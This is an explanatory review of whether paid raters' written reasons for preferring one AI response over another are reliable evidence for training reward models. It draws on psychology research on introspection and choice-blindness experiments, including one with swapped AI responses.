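# Crowd raters' written reasons as evidence for training models to write better text

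## What raters' written reasons are and what they are used for

A rationale is the short free-text reason that a paid rater writes for preferring one piece of text to another. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people to make thousands of these choices and use them to train the models to write text that people like better. Some projects also ask for the reasons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of just over 40,000 pairs for which the chipmaker Nvidia required a reason with every choice. Unlike a choice alone, a reason seems to identify the quality that made the difference, which is what developers most want to know. Researchers disagree about whether a rater's reason is good enough evidence to train models for the quality it names.

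### From choices to a reward model

A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it cannot easily check whether a story has pace. Wang and colleagues give writing an engaging story as their example of a task that still needs human judges. Developers therefore ask people to compare answers. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

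In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees a prompt (the request that a user typed) and two responses to it, and marks which response is better. Nvidia's raters picked from six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could not mark a tie, but they could mark that neither response was valid. Three to five people judged each pair independently. The researchers kept the three scores that were closest together and dropped the pair if those three lay more than two points apart. Otherwise, they used the rounded average of the three as the preference label. Other developers keep only the winner. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early work collected answers on an eight-step scale but reduced them to win or lose for training.

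Crowd raters usually do this work. A vendor recruits them in large numbers and gives them written guidelines. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions worked on Nvidia's set. They needed a relevant degree for science questions and software experience for code, while the requirements for general prompts were lower. Lambert estimates that a small contract costs roughly $500,000, and adds that as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Nvidia's sets are the largest recent public ones, so much of what outsiders know about written reasons comes from a small number of datasets.

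A developer cannot ask a person about every response a model writes during training. The labels therefore go into a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects that number to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

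The sigmoid turns any gap in score into a probability. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the gap is 1 and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 would prefer A. Equal scores give an even split, and a gap of 3 gives about 95 in 100. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its internal numbers to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, point out that the formula uses only gaps, so adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

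The developer then trains the writing model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original version. The writing model learns to produce more of whatever raised the score, whether or not any rater would have defended it.

### Fitted weights

In an invented example, a user asks for a note warning the neighbours about building work next week. Text A is one plain paragraph of 50 words that gives the dates, the hours and a phone number for problems. Text B is 150 words long. It opens with a cheerful greeting, gives the same dates and hours in a bulleted list and apologises for the noise, but it leaves out the phone number and contains one spelling mistake. A rater marks B as better.

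Suppose the reward were a plain weighted sum of text features, meaning properties that anyone can measure in the text itself:

r = 0.5 × length in hundreds of words + 0.7 × bulleted list (1 if present, 0 if not) − 0.2 × number of spelling mistakes

Text A scores 0.25, and Text B scores 0.75 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.25. The gap is 1 again, so this reward model predicts that 73 raters in 100 would choose B. The phone number doesn't affect the scores, because the sum has no term for it.

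Researchers don't know the weights beforehand, so they estimate them from raters' choices. Liu and colleagues show that when the reward has this form, the Bradley-Terry model becomes a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The regression uses the differences between the two texts, which for the neighbours' note are 100 words, one list and one spelling mistake. It finds the weights that make thousands of recorded choices most probable. Each of these fitted weights measures how strongly a text feature predicts raters' choices after accounting for the other features in the sum.

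Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, estimated weights of this kind on PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored up to four models' answers to the same prompt from 1 to 100. They computed twelve features, including length and formatting, for each of 29,347 responses and put them on a common scale so that their weights could be compared. Because participants gave scores instead of picking winners, the weights are in rating points, but they can be interpreted the same way.

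A fitted weight helps predict raters' choices but does not by itself identify what caused them. If longer responses in a dataset also tend to be more accurate, and nobody measured accuracy, the weight on length will include the effect of accuracy. Choices also can't reveal anything about a feature on which the paired texts never differ. If no pair differed over a phone number, for example, adding more such pairs would not produce a weight for it.

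The reward models that companies train are harder still to interpret, because they start from a language model's internal representation of the text rather than a short list of named features. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, that representation is a list of 8,192 numbers, none of them labelled "clarity". According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, published alongside Lambert's text, the reward model's single score compresses tone, format, length and taste together with the rater's psychology and the interface the rater used. A developer will not learn what people liked about text B by inspecting the reward model, which is a large part of the appeal of asking the raters.

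### What a rationale looks like, and its uses

The rater of the neighbours' note explains the choice by writing, "B is better because it gives the neighbours more information." At ten words, this would just meet Nvidia's requirement of one or two sentences and 10 to 50 words. Being informative is a perceived quality, a property as the rater experiences it, unlike text features such as length and bullet points. Raters mostly write about perceived qualities, while reward models respond to whatever in the text correlates with the raters' choices.

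The simplest use of a rationale is quality control. Raters who have to write something specific about two texts will find it harder to click through without reading them, and a supervisor can catch those who try. When OpenAI asked members of the public to write criteria for good answers, its researchers removed entries such as "+1" and "I like this" for not following the instructions (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). Nvidia's researchers found that nearly all the justifications in an earlier set mentioned both responses, and they took this as a sign that raters had followed the guidelines and compared the two. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the reason is true, as long as it shows that the rater read the texts.

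People also use rationales to explain labels. Someone auditing a dataset wants to know whether B won because A contained an error or because A was curt, and the label alone doesn't show which. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the paper on that earlier Nvidia set, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) say they collected justifications for interpretability. They found terms related to complexity in only 0.6 per cent of the justifications and concluded that complexity barely affected the judgments. That conclusion assumes that raters mention what influenced them, which needs its own evidence.

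The most ambitious use of raters' reasons is to decide which qualities to train for. OpenAI has partly done this. In one exercise, participants ranked four responses to each prompt, explained their choices and wrote criteria, and OpenAI turned all of this into proposals for its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Hitzig and colleagues later converted the criteria into a numerical score for any response. When they compared new responses, raters preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. This is a modest improvement on guessing, and it concerns contested topics such as universal basic income more than the quality of prose. It also doesn't show whether a model trained to satisfy the criteria would write better answers.

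### Three claims a rationale may have to support

Each of these uses depends on a different claim about a rationale: that it agrees with the label, that it names what caused the choice, or that it names a quality worth optimising. People move from one claim to another without noticing, and the neighbours' note shows why they should not.

Agreement between the reason and the label is the easiest property to check. The rater marked B and wrote in favour of B, so the two agree. If the rater had marked B and written "A is better because it has a phone number", they would have clicked the wrong box. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often form a preference on the spot and sometimes answer without having one. A reason can still agree with a label produced in either of these ways.

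Now suppose a researcher removes the bullet points from text B without changing any words, then shows the pair to a large group of similar raters, and most of them choose A. Text B still contains the same information, so the bullets must have tipped the original choice. The original rationale agrees with the label but doesn't mention the bullets that caused it.

Perhaps the bullets made text B feel more informative, and the rater reported that feeling accurately. Chen and colleagues distinguish reporting a perceived quality from identifying the cues that go with it. Even so, the rationale would mislead a developer, because B contained no more practical information than A and lacked the phone number.

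Suppose instead that the rater writes "B is better because of the bullet points", and the experiment confirms it. The reason then agrees with the label and identifies the cause of the preference, but the developer still shouldn't train for bullet points. A quality is worth optimising if more of it makes the text better for its readers across all the requests the model will receive. A model trained to use more bullet points would put them in letters of condolence and short stories, and the neighbours would still have no number to ring.

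A written reason can also name a quality worth training for even though that quality did not decide the rater's choice. "Gives more information" might be an excellent thing to train for, since neighbours do want to know whom to call. But if the rater chose the note for its bullets, a developer who trains on the labels alone will get bullets. Training for information instead may be right, but the written reason cannot justify that by itself. The developer needs separate grounds for thinking that information makes such notes better, for instance that neighbours who received the fuller note had fewer questions.

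### Four views of what the reasons are worth

The most favourable view of raters' written reasons is that they are good evidence, because a rater who has just read two texts closely can report much of what they noticed and weighed. Another view is that raters choose first and then make up a plausible explanation, much as people in choice blindness experiments defend an option they never picked. A third is that the reasons mostly repeat the task, so raters told to judge correctness and clarity will write about correctness and clarity whatever influenced their choice. The most troubling view for anyone collecting labels is that having to give a reason changes the choice itself, so a project that asks for reasons ends up with different labels from one that does not.

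## The case that reasons are good evidence

### What people can report about their own thinking

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) gives the fullest defence of using people's accounts of their own thinking as evidence. At the time, many psychologists regarded such accounts as a source of hunches that other measurements had to confirm. Ericsson and Simon replied that psychologists already trusted what participants told them whenever a spoken answer to a problem counted as a result. They proposed to treat a report like any other measurement and to ask how a person produces it and which kind of memory it comes from.

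In their model, a person attends to only a little information at a time and holds it in short-term memory, which has room for perhaps four familiar items. People who describe what is in their short-term memory will usually do so correctly. Once attention moves on, some of the information passes into long-term memory, where a later search may miss it or find something similar instead. Other information never reaches short-term memory. Recognising a familiar pattern can take a tenth of a second or less and leaves no intermediate steps to describe, and after long practice, slower processes leave none either. If a researcher asks about something that a person never attended to, the person will infer an answer, which can sound just like a memory.

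Ericsson and Simon concluded from this that a report can be trusted only if the person attended to the information, is asked about it immediately, and is asked about a particular occasion rather than their habits in general. Someone who volunteers that she was working towards a certain subgoal also gives better evidence than someone who says yes when asked whether she was, because anyone can say yes without consulting their memory.

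Much of the evidence they gathered comes from simple sorting tasks, including one experiment that at first seemed to refute them. Verplanck and Oskamp rewarded people for sorting illustrated cards correctly. People put the card in the right pile on 71.8 per cent of trials but stated a correct rule on only 48.4 per cent, as if they were following a rule they could not put into words. Dulany and O'Connell reanalysed the experiment in 1963 and found that guessing accounted for the gap. With two piles, a person who knows the answer on a share k of the trials and guesses on the rest will be right on k + (1 − k)/2 of them. If that share is 0.718, then k is 0.436, which is close to the 48.4 per cent of trials on which people stated the rule. Dulany and O'Connell also checked 34,408 trials and found that on all but 11, participants had put the card where they had said it would go. When Schwartz asked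 people in 1966 why they had placed each card as they did, their reasons fitted the placement on all but 2 of 1,962 trials.

These figures show close agreement between reasons and choices. In the trials that Dulany and O'Connell checked, the stated rule even predicted the choice. But the participants were consciously testing rules, and a rule about cards is much easier to put into words than a preference between two letters.

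Nisbett and Wilson had already made the best-known argument on the other side in 1977. They reviewed a large number of experiments and concluded that people often cannot report what influenced their judgments, and offer a theory about it instead. Ericsson and Simon accepted most of the findings but disputed the conclusion. In some of the experiments, the question contained so much background that participants could answer without remembering anything. In others, researchers asked people why they had behaved differently from a group they had never met, a comparison nobody could remember. In most of the experiments, researchers waited too long to ask. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves allowed that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and how they evaluate things, which is roughly what Ericsson and Simon claimed people can report.

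### Which conditions a rating task meets

Crowd raters are better placed to explain their judgments than most of the people in the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed. A rater has actually compared the two texts and writes about them shortly after reading them, usually with both still on the screen. For example, a rater who noticed that only one of two notes to the neighbours had a phone number could keep that in mind while deciding and report it truthfully.

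Accurate reasons are harder to give for longer texts, because raters can't hold two answers of several hundred words in short-term memory. They have to rely on long-term memory or reread the answers to explain their choice. Timing also matters, because most raters write their reason after they have decided. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that reports people gave while making a decision contained more material, and revealed more about the steps leading to it, than reports they gave afterwards.

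The hardest condition to meet is that raters must have noticed what influenced them. They usually notice a missing date or a factual error, but a tidy layout may affect them so quickly that they are left with only a general sense that the text is clear. Practice could make this worse, since someone who has judged hundreds of pairs may do it partly by habit and have less to report than a beginner. Projects that value experienced raters for their accuracy may therefore be getting less detailed reasons.

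Asking for a reason also goes against Ericsson and Simon's advice. They classed requests for motives among those that force people to infer, because in many activities the reasons "may not be available directly or even at all". They also expected such requests to change people's thinking. Under their approach, raters would say what they notice as they read, and the researcher would do the explaining.

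Even a truthful reason leaves things out. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who considered a report "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". They also describe an experiment in which people learned a concept and wrote down the rule they were using, in about eight words on average. A week later, the same people and a group of strangers sorted new examples using only the written rules. All the sortings agreed well, so the rules were informative. But the original participants agreed more closely with the strangers than with their own earlier sorting, so they had known more than they wrote. A rationale of one or two sentences probably loses at least as much. This counts against the conclusion of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues that complexity hardly affected their raters. On Ericsson and Simon's account, a rater's mention of something may be good evidence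 that the rater noticed it, but not mentioning it is poor evidence that it had no influence.

### Experiments with required rationales

Computer scientists started asking for rationales to help programs learn faster. In 2007 Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko were training a program to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. One of the researchers and two students highlighted the words and phrases that indicated whether to see the film or avoid it, so that the program could learn from these as well as from the label. The highlighting doubled the time they needed, according to *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), and Zaidan and his co-authors did not examine whether it affected the labels.

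In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) studied that question with anonymous workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers rated a web page's relevance to a search query on a four-point scale from "Definitely Not Relevant" to "Definitely Relevant". The researchers used 700 pages from 43 search topics and collected five judgments of each page under each version of the task. In one version, workers gave only the rating. In another, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. The researchers compared the ratings with existing judgments by trusted assessors from TREC, a long-running American programme for evaluating search engines.

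| | Rating only | Rating and copied excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, one worker, two grades | 65% | 80% |
| Correct, five workers combined, two grades | 86% | 92% |
| Correct, one worker, three grades | 47% | 64% |
| Correct, five workers combined, three grades | 75% | 84% |
| Agreement between workers, two grades (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

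The researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated these figures, so the whole gain came from requiring people to supply one. The requirement did not raise the cost per page, since both versions paid five cents. Workers who had completed at least 20 pages also took almost the same time on both versions. They were only 8 per cent of workers but produced about half of the judgments. Their first few pages took much longer, and their times fell more slowly when they had to find an excerpt.

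The version with excerpts looked slower but paid the same, which may have put off less conscientious workers, as Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge. They also checked whether it had attracted more experienced workers, using the 43 per cent of the data that remained after a later loss. The share of experienced workers was similar in both versions, and accuracy was higher with excerpts among both beginners (74.7 against 61.5 per cent) and experienced workers (78.5 against 63 per cent). This rules out experience as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule out conscientiousness.

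The excerpts themselves helped identify wrong ratings. When McDonnell and colleagues discarded judgments whose excerpts overlapped little with those of other workers on the same page, the combined accuracy of five workers rose from 92 to 96 per cent. In another version, a second worker saw the first one's rating and excerpt and could confirm or change the rating. This review reduced the share of wrong judgments from 22 to 4 per cent and introduced no new errors. In one case, a worker had marked a page "Definitely Not Relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt but had copied a passage inviting readers to adopt a rescue dog. The reviewer saw at once that the rating must have been a slip.

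The filtering result has not held up well. In *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) collected roughly 25,000 judgments on 5,000 page-topic pairs, and the same filters lowered accuracy in this larger set. The 2020 article reports both results without resolving the conflict.

Free-text reasons, the kind Nvidia collected, have a weaker record. Kutlu and colleagues describe a 2017 image-labelling experiment in which Chang and co-workers found that asking people to justify their labels in their own words did not, on its own, improve accuracy. In 2016, Drapeau and co-workers had obtained better labels by having people justify an answer and then reconsider it after reading an argument for the opposite one, but spending the same money on more labels gave higher accuracy. Kutlu and colleagues preferred excerpts because a program can check that the words occur on the page, whereas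 free text is hard to verify and often isn't a reason at all.

Excerpts cannot show every fault in a piece of writing. A worker can copy a passage to prove that a page is relevant, but no single passage can prove that a page is irrelevant. Likewise, a rater cannot highlight a phone number that is missing from a note to the neighbours, or copy a phrase to show that a story drags. Free text can describe such faults, so a project that wants to know about them has to accept reasons that are harder to check.

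Research on crowd fact-checking has since extended this work to less clear-cut judgments. For *In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano (2023) collected thousands of ratings from people with no training in fact-checking, who judged how true public statements were. In his experiments on COVID-19, he also analysed the sources and justifications they gave. The ratings often matched those of experts and improved as workers gained experience. This is encouraging evidence that crowd ratings can be accurate, but a person can rate a statement correctly and still misdescribe how they reached the rating.

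### What better labels prove

The main objection to using the relevance experiments to support this view is that a rater's explanation may not be what produced the verdict. The experiments show that people who must give a rationale judge more accurately. The most likely reason is that they read more carefully, since, as McDonnell and colleagues argue, inventing a plausible excerpt for a random answer takes about as much effort as doing the job honestly. Accuracy could improve in this way even if the excerpt did not produce the rating. The researchers designed their overlap filter on the assumption that workers would look for the first plausible passage that justified a rating, which comes close to assuming that the rating came first.

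Attention is one of Ericsson and Simon's conditions for accurate verbal reports, so a task that makes raters read closely may improve their reasons as well as their labels, because they can report on more of each text. The second workers' corrections also suggest that the excerpts were useful, since reviewers could hardly have corrected so many errors if the excerpts had been worthless.

But relevance is an unusually favourable case. A passage about rescue dogs makes a page relevant to someone who wants to adopt a dog, and it is also the passage most likely to have convinced the worker. With the neighbours' note, the evidence for a verdict could differ from what caused it. Relevance judgments can also be checked against correct answers, which don't exist for judgments of prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found that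 trained writers and general readers can have opposite preferences. To find out whether people know what drove their choices, a researcher has to compare their explanations with the choices themselves.

### Stated weights and fitted weights

Psychologists have made that comparison for decades, mostly outside AI, in a field called self-insight research. A typical participant judges dozens of invented cases, such as flats to rent, each with a short list of attributes. The researcher fits weights to the judgments, much as a developer does with text features, and then asks the participant how much each attribute counted. If the two sets of weights match, the participant has insight into their own judgment.

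Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971 and found that people tended to overstate the importance of minor attributes and understate how heavily they relied on one or two major ones. Suppose a tenant's choices give weights of 70 for rent, 20 for the journey to work and 10 for daylight, but the tenant reports 40, 30 and 30. The tenant correctly ranks rent first but greatly understates its weight. Correlation, the usual measure of the match, is still 0.99 because it reflects the pattern of the weights and ignores how far apart they are.

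This error is less damaging for written reasons than it sounds. A rationale of a sentence or two mostly names the main consideration, and the tenant would have named the right one. But when a rater lists several qualities and a developer uses the number of mentions to measure importance, minor considerations will look more important than they were.

Reilly and Doherty suspected that part of the apparent lack of insight came from how researchers asked. In studies published in 1989 and 1992, they had students judge people described by a set of attributes, such as possible roommates. Instead of relying only on the weights that students stated, they showed each student the fitted weights of several people and asked which set was theirs. Many students recognised their own. People may thus know more about their judgment than they can express in numbers, and perhaps more than they can write in a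 sentence. Offering raters a list of possible reasons to pick from, however, would be the kind of leading question that Ericsson and Simon warned about. Reilly and Doherty could at least check whether a student had picked the right weights.

A mismatch can also come from the researcher's model. A tenant might rule out every flat above a certain rent and then take the brightest one left. If the researcher models this choice as a weighted sum of attributes, the tenant's honest description of it will look mistaken. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, designed a method that allows for different strategies. In five studies, participants chose between options such as homes or films and then reported how they believed they had chosen. The researchers used computational models to infer each person's process from their choices,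 and compared it with the report.

Some recent evidence is less favourable to this view. Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choice, had 471 people make 27 choices between pairs of foods that varied on nine attributes, and then rank the attributes. The top of the ranking matched what their choices implied for only 12.9 per cent of them. But 27 choices are very few for estimating the importance of nine attributes, so some of the mismatch probably reflects errors in the estimates rather than in people's knowledge of themselves.

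How much of this carries over to writing depends on how similar judging a text is to judging a flat or a packet of cereal. In the product studies, the researcher lists and names the attributes, so participants are bound to attend to them and have the right words for them. A rater of texts has to find the qualities and name them, and the researcher has to guess which features to measure, as Chen and colleagues had to for PRISM. Product studies can also vary the attributes independently, so that a cheap flat is as likely to be bright as dark. In ordinary texts, a longer answer usually contains more information and more formatting, so even a rater with perfect insight might not be able to tell which of the three made the difference.

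Some judgments of text resemble choices between products. When one answer gives the wrong date or ignores half of the question, the difference is distinct and easy to name, so raters' reasons deserve about as much trust as a tenant's remark that the rent was too high. Reasons such as "clearer" or "flows better" deserve less trust, because they summarise an impression that many features could have produced.

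If Ericsson and Simon's conditions are right, people should give false reasons mainly when they are asked late or asked to generalise. Choice blindness is hard to explain that way, because people are asked promptly about one particular choice, and some still give reasons for an option they turned down.

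## The case that reasons are made up after the choice

Long before the first choice blindness experiments, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) claimed in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that when people explain a judgment, they mostly work out what would plausibly lead someone to it and give that as their reason.

### Reasons drawn from common sense

The most famous evidence for this claim is a study in which Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The four pairs were identical, but people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

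Nisbett and Wilson thought that people get most of their ideas about what counts as a sensible reason from their culture, and check them only lightly against the facts. For example, the knit of a stocking seems a sensible reason to prefer it, but its position on a table doesn't. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people may have asked herself why people enjoy parties, then checked that her worst enemies weren't there. A rater could explain a choice between two texts in the same way. She might think that being informative is a good reason to prefer a text, see that the note to the neighbours contains some information, and give that as her reason.

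In one of their experiments, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib, some a version without a description of the baby, and some a version without either. The cuts made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, with average ratings less than 0.1 apart on a seven-point scale. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the crib passage said that it had increased the impact. Students whose version lacked the passage were shown it afterwards and predicted much the same effect. A rater who says they prefer a story for its "vivid detail" could be wrong in the same way.

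Liking something can also change how people see its qualities. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) filmed two interviews with the same college teacher, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one found them irritating. Students who disliked him said that these traits had lowered their opinion of him, when their dislike had actually made the traits seem irritating. Similarly, a rater who likes a text for its layout may come to find it clearer, then write "clearer" as the reason for choosing it.

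Common sense is often right, so a reason worked out this way can be correct by luck. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read the file of an applicant for a crisis counsellor job. The researchers varied five details, including whether she had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The participants judged the applicant and then said how much each detail had influenced each judgment. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would influence them.

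| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation of participants' reports with the real effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The participants were right about what had influenced their judgments of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate. For the other judgments, participants and observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the case. By this standard, a rater who writes "B is more accurate" may be right about why they chose B without giving any evidence that they know why, because anyone would guess that accuracy matters.

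This standard can miss real self-knowledge. A participant who clearly remembered that the applicant's credentials had impressed her would give the same answer as an observer who guessed, so equal accuracy doesn't show that both reached it the same way. Critics also objected to the statistical tests in the applicant experiment, and a reanalysis found evidence that participants did have some access to their own judgments. The debate then stalled, which Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, attribute to the difficulty of separating everything that might influence participants' and observers' reports.

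Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen the situations they studied largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, although their own predictions of what would matter were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also allowed that some shoppers in the stocking experiment may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptical readings of the experiment mistake what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper who says that the right-hand pair felt better made may be describing her impression truthfully, even if it felt that way only because she examined it last. She is wrong only about what caused the impression. A rater can make the same mistake when the note to the neighbours seems informative because of its bullet points.

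### Swapped photographs

The stocking experiment shows that shoppers as a group overlooked the effect of position, but it cannot show that any particular shopper gave a false reason. Someone who chose the right-hand pair might have chosen it in any position. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a method that could detect false reasons from individuals. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

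Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. The researchers put the total at no more than 26 per cent after adding every swap that people claimed in a later interview to have noticed. Participants detected more swaps when they had no time limit, but it made no difference whether the two women looked alike. Of those who had missed every swap, 84 per cent believed they would notice such a trick.

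Most participants readily explained a choice they had not made. Some praised features that only the swapped photograph had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others described the photograph they had chosen, for example praising a woman's smile when the woman in the picture they were holding looked solemn. Independent judges rated the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between those for swapped photographs and those for real choices.

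Johansson and colleagues suspected that their judges might have missed subtler signs, so in 2006 they analysed the wording of 391 spoken explanations from a new group of 80 people. They counted hedges, pauses, laughter, nouns and adjectives, among other things. They made more than 50 comparisons and found two significant differences. When people spoke for up to a minute, they used slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives about photographs they had really chosen. Neither difference appeared in the earlier study's explanations, and at the usual statistical threshold, chance alone would produce two or three in that many comparisons.

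The researchers offered a radical reading of these results, in which people normally invent their reasons and a truthful reason is the exception that needs proof. The experiments support a weaker claim, that nobody can tell from the wording of a reason whether its author made it up. Failing to detect some invented reasons doesn't show that the other reasons are invented too. But the weaker claim is still a problem for anyone with a dataset of rationales, because it means that a detailed, confident rationale deserves no more trust than a hesitant one.

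To notice a swap, a person must remember which option they picked and compare it with the one in front of them, whereas explaining the choice requires knowing what made them pick it. Someone might remember the face and have no idea why they liked it, or know that they always prefer a smile and fail to check the card. The best evidence against a reason is therefore its content, as when a person praises hair that the woman they chose didn't have.

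### Swapped texts

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied this method to the kind of comparison developers use to train models. He recruited 50 paid participants through the research site Prolific and showed each of them 20 pairs of AI responses from a public dataset that Anthropic built for training reward models. For each pair, participants read the start of a conversation and selected the better of two responses shown side by side. For ten of the 20 pairs, a new page then displayed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification.

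On four of those ten pages, Wu displayed the response that the participant had rejected. The page did not show the other response or the displayed response's letter, so participants could notice the swap only by remembering what they had read. They could not paste text into the box, and the website rejected justifications that were too short, too repetitive or not in English.

Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91 per cent unreported. Wu gives a margin of error of 86 to 94 per cent, but that assumes the 200 trials were independent. They came from 50 people with four trials each, and 39 of those people reported none of their swaps, so the real uncertainty is greater.

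The 91 per cent figure shows how often people failed to object, but their justifications show more about where reasons come from. Wu had language models sort all 200 justifications by which response they described.

| What the justification described | Trials | Share of the 182 unreported swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | (reported) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
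| The response originally chosen | 69 | 38% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| The swapped response | 42 | 23% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither in particular | 71 | 39% | "Good response. I like it" |

The 42 justifications that described the swapped response are the strongest evidence that raters make up reasons after choosing. One participant, judging answers to a question about why people call Lucifer the "morning star", chose a response explaining that people came to associate the planet Venus with the Devil. The justification page instead displayed a response claiming that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate" for that claim. This reason cannot explain the original choice, yet it would seem sensible to anyone who read it beside the swapped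 response. In an ordinary project, the page displays the response the rater really chose, so a reason made up in this way would go unnoticed.

The 69 justifications that described the original choice are evidence against the claim that reasons are made up afterwards. These participants wrote about a response that was no longer on the screen, so they must have remembered something about it. Of the 111 justifications that weren't vague, 69 (62 per cent) matched the response the participant had originally chosen. This supports Ericsson and Simon's view that people can report what they attended to if asked promptly. It doesn't show that the remembered quality decided the choice, since a participant could remember that a response went into detail about Columbus but have preferred it for its tone.

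The 71 vague justifications would fit almost any response. They neither show that people invent reasons nor give a developer anything to train for. A 10-to-50-word requirement like Nvidia's might discourage a reason as short as "Good response. I like it", but a 30-word reason can also be vague.

### How far the text experiment can be trusted

Many of Wu's pairs were probably close to ties, and people have little reason to remember which of two responses they clicked if both seemed equally good. His participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. He excluded nearly identical pairs, but his filter required only slightly more than a tenth of the characters to differ. Wu found that language models acting as judges were more likely to accept a false account of their choice when their original preference was weak. In the photograph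 experiments, the similarity of the faces made no difference, but two very different faces can still be equally attractive. Wu also notes that in earlier studies people immediately spotted 33 to 50 per cent of reversed answers to moral questions, where they presumably cared more about their answers.

Professional rating websites often keep both responses on the screen while the rater writes, which should make a swap easier to spot, though it might help less than one would expect. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues gave 40 people the wrong photograph after three of their choices, asked for a reason and a rating, and then had them rate the photograph they had actually picked. People noticed 11 per cent of the swaps at once and only another 9 per cent when they saw their original choice again. They mentioned a further 13 per cent at the end. Two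 texts side by side, with the chosen one marked, would still be a stronger reminder than two photographs shown in succession.

The compulsory text box may also have led participants to invent some of their reasons. Participants who felt that something was wrong could either complain to the researcher who was paying them or write a sentence about the response on the page, and the website would not let them continue without a sentence. Wu acknowledges that requiring a justification could have increased detection by making people read more closely, or reduced it by making them write something regardless.

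Some participants seem to have known more than they wrote. Of the 50, 11 reported at least one swap during the task, and another 9 described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu takes this as evidence that people went along with the swaps even when they were aware of them. The nine might equally have realised only when the questionnaire prompted them. In either case, their justifications don't show that they were mistaken about their own choices.

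Language models coded the justifications. This matters little for detection, because it is easy to see whether someone wrote that the response was not the one they chose, but it is harder to decide which response a reason describes. Four models did the initial sorting, and a manual check of every case led to three changes. Three more models then re-examined the justifications that seemed to describe the swapped response, which led to 13 changes. Wu did not repeat this second review for the other groups of justifications, and he says that further human checking of a sample would increase confidence in the results.

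A more important gap is that Wu sorted only the justifications from swapped trials. His participants also wrote about 300 justifications for responses they had actually chosen, and he reports that these were similar in length and timing to those from swapped trials. If about 39 per cent of them were equally vague, then vagueness is just how these raters write. If some of them happened to fit the rejected response, then some of the 69 and the 42 are coincidences too. Without a comparison between the two sets, the shares in the table are best read as rough estimates of how often each kind of reason occurs when the display is wrong.

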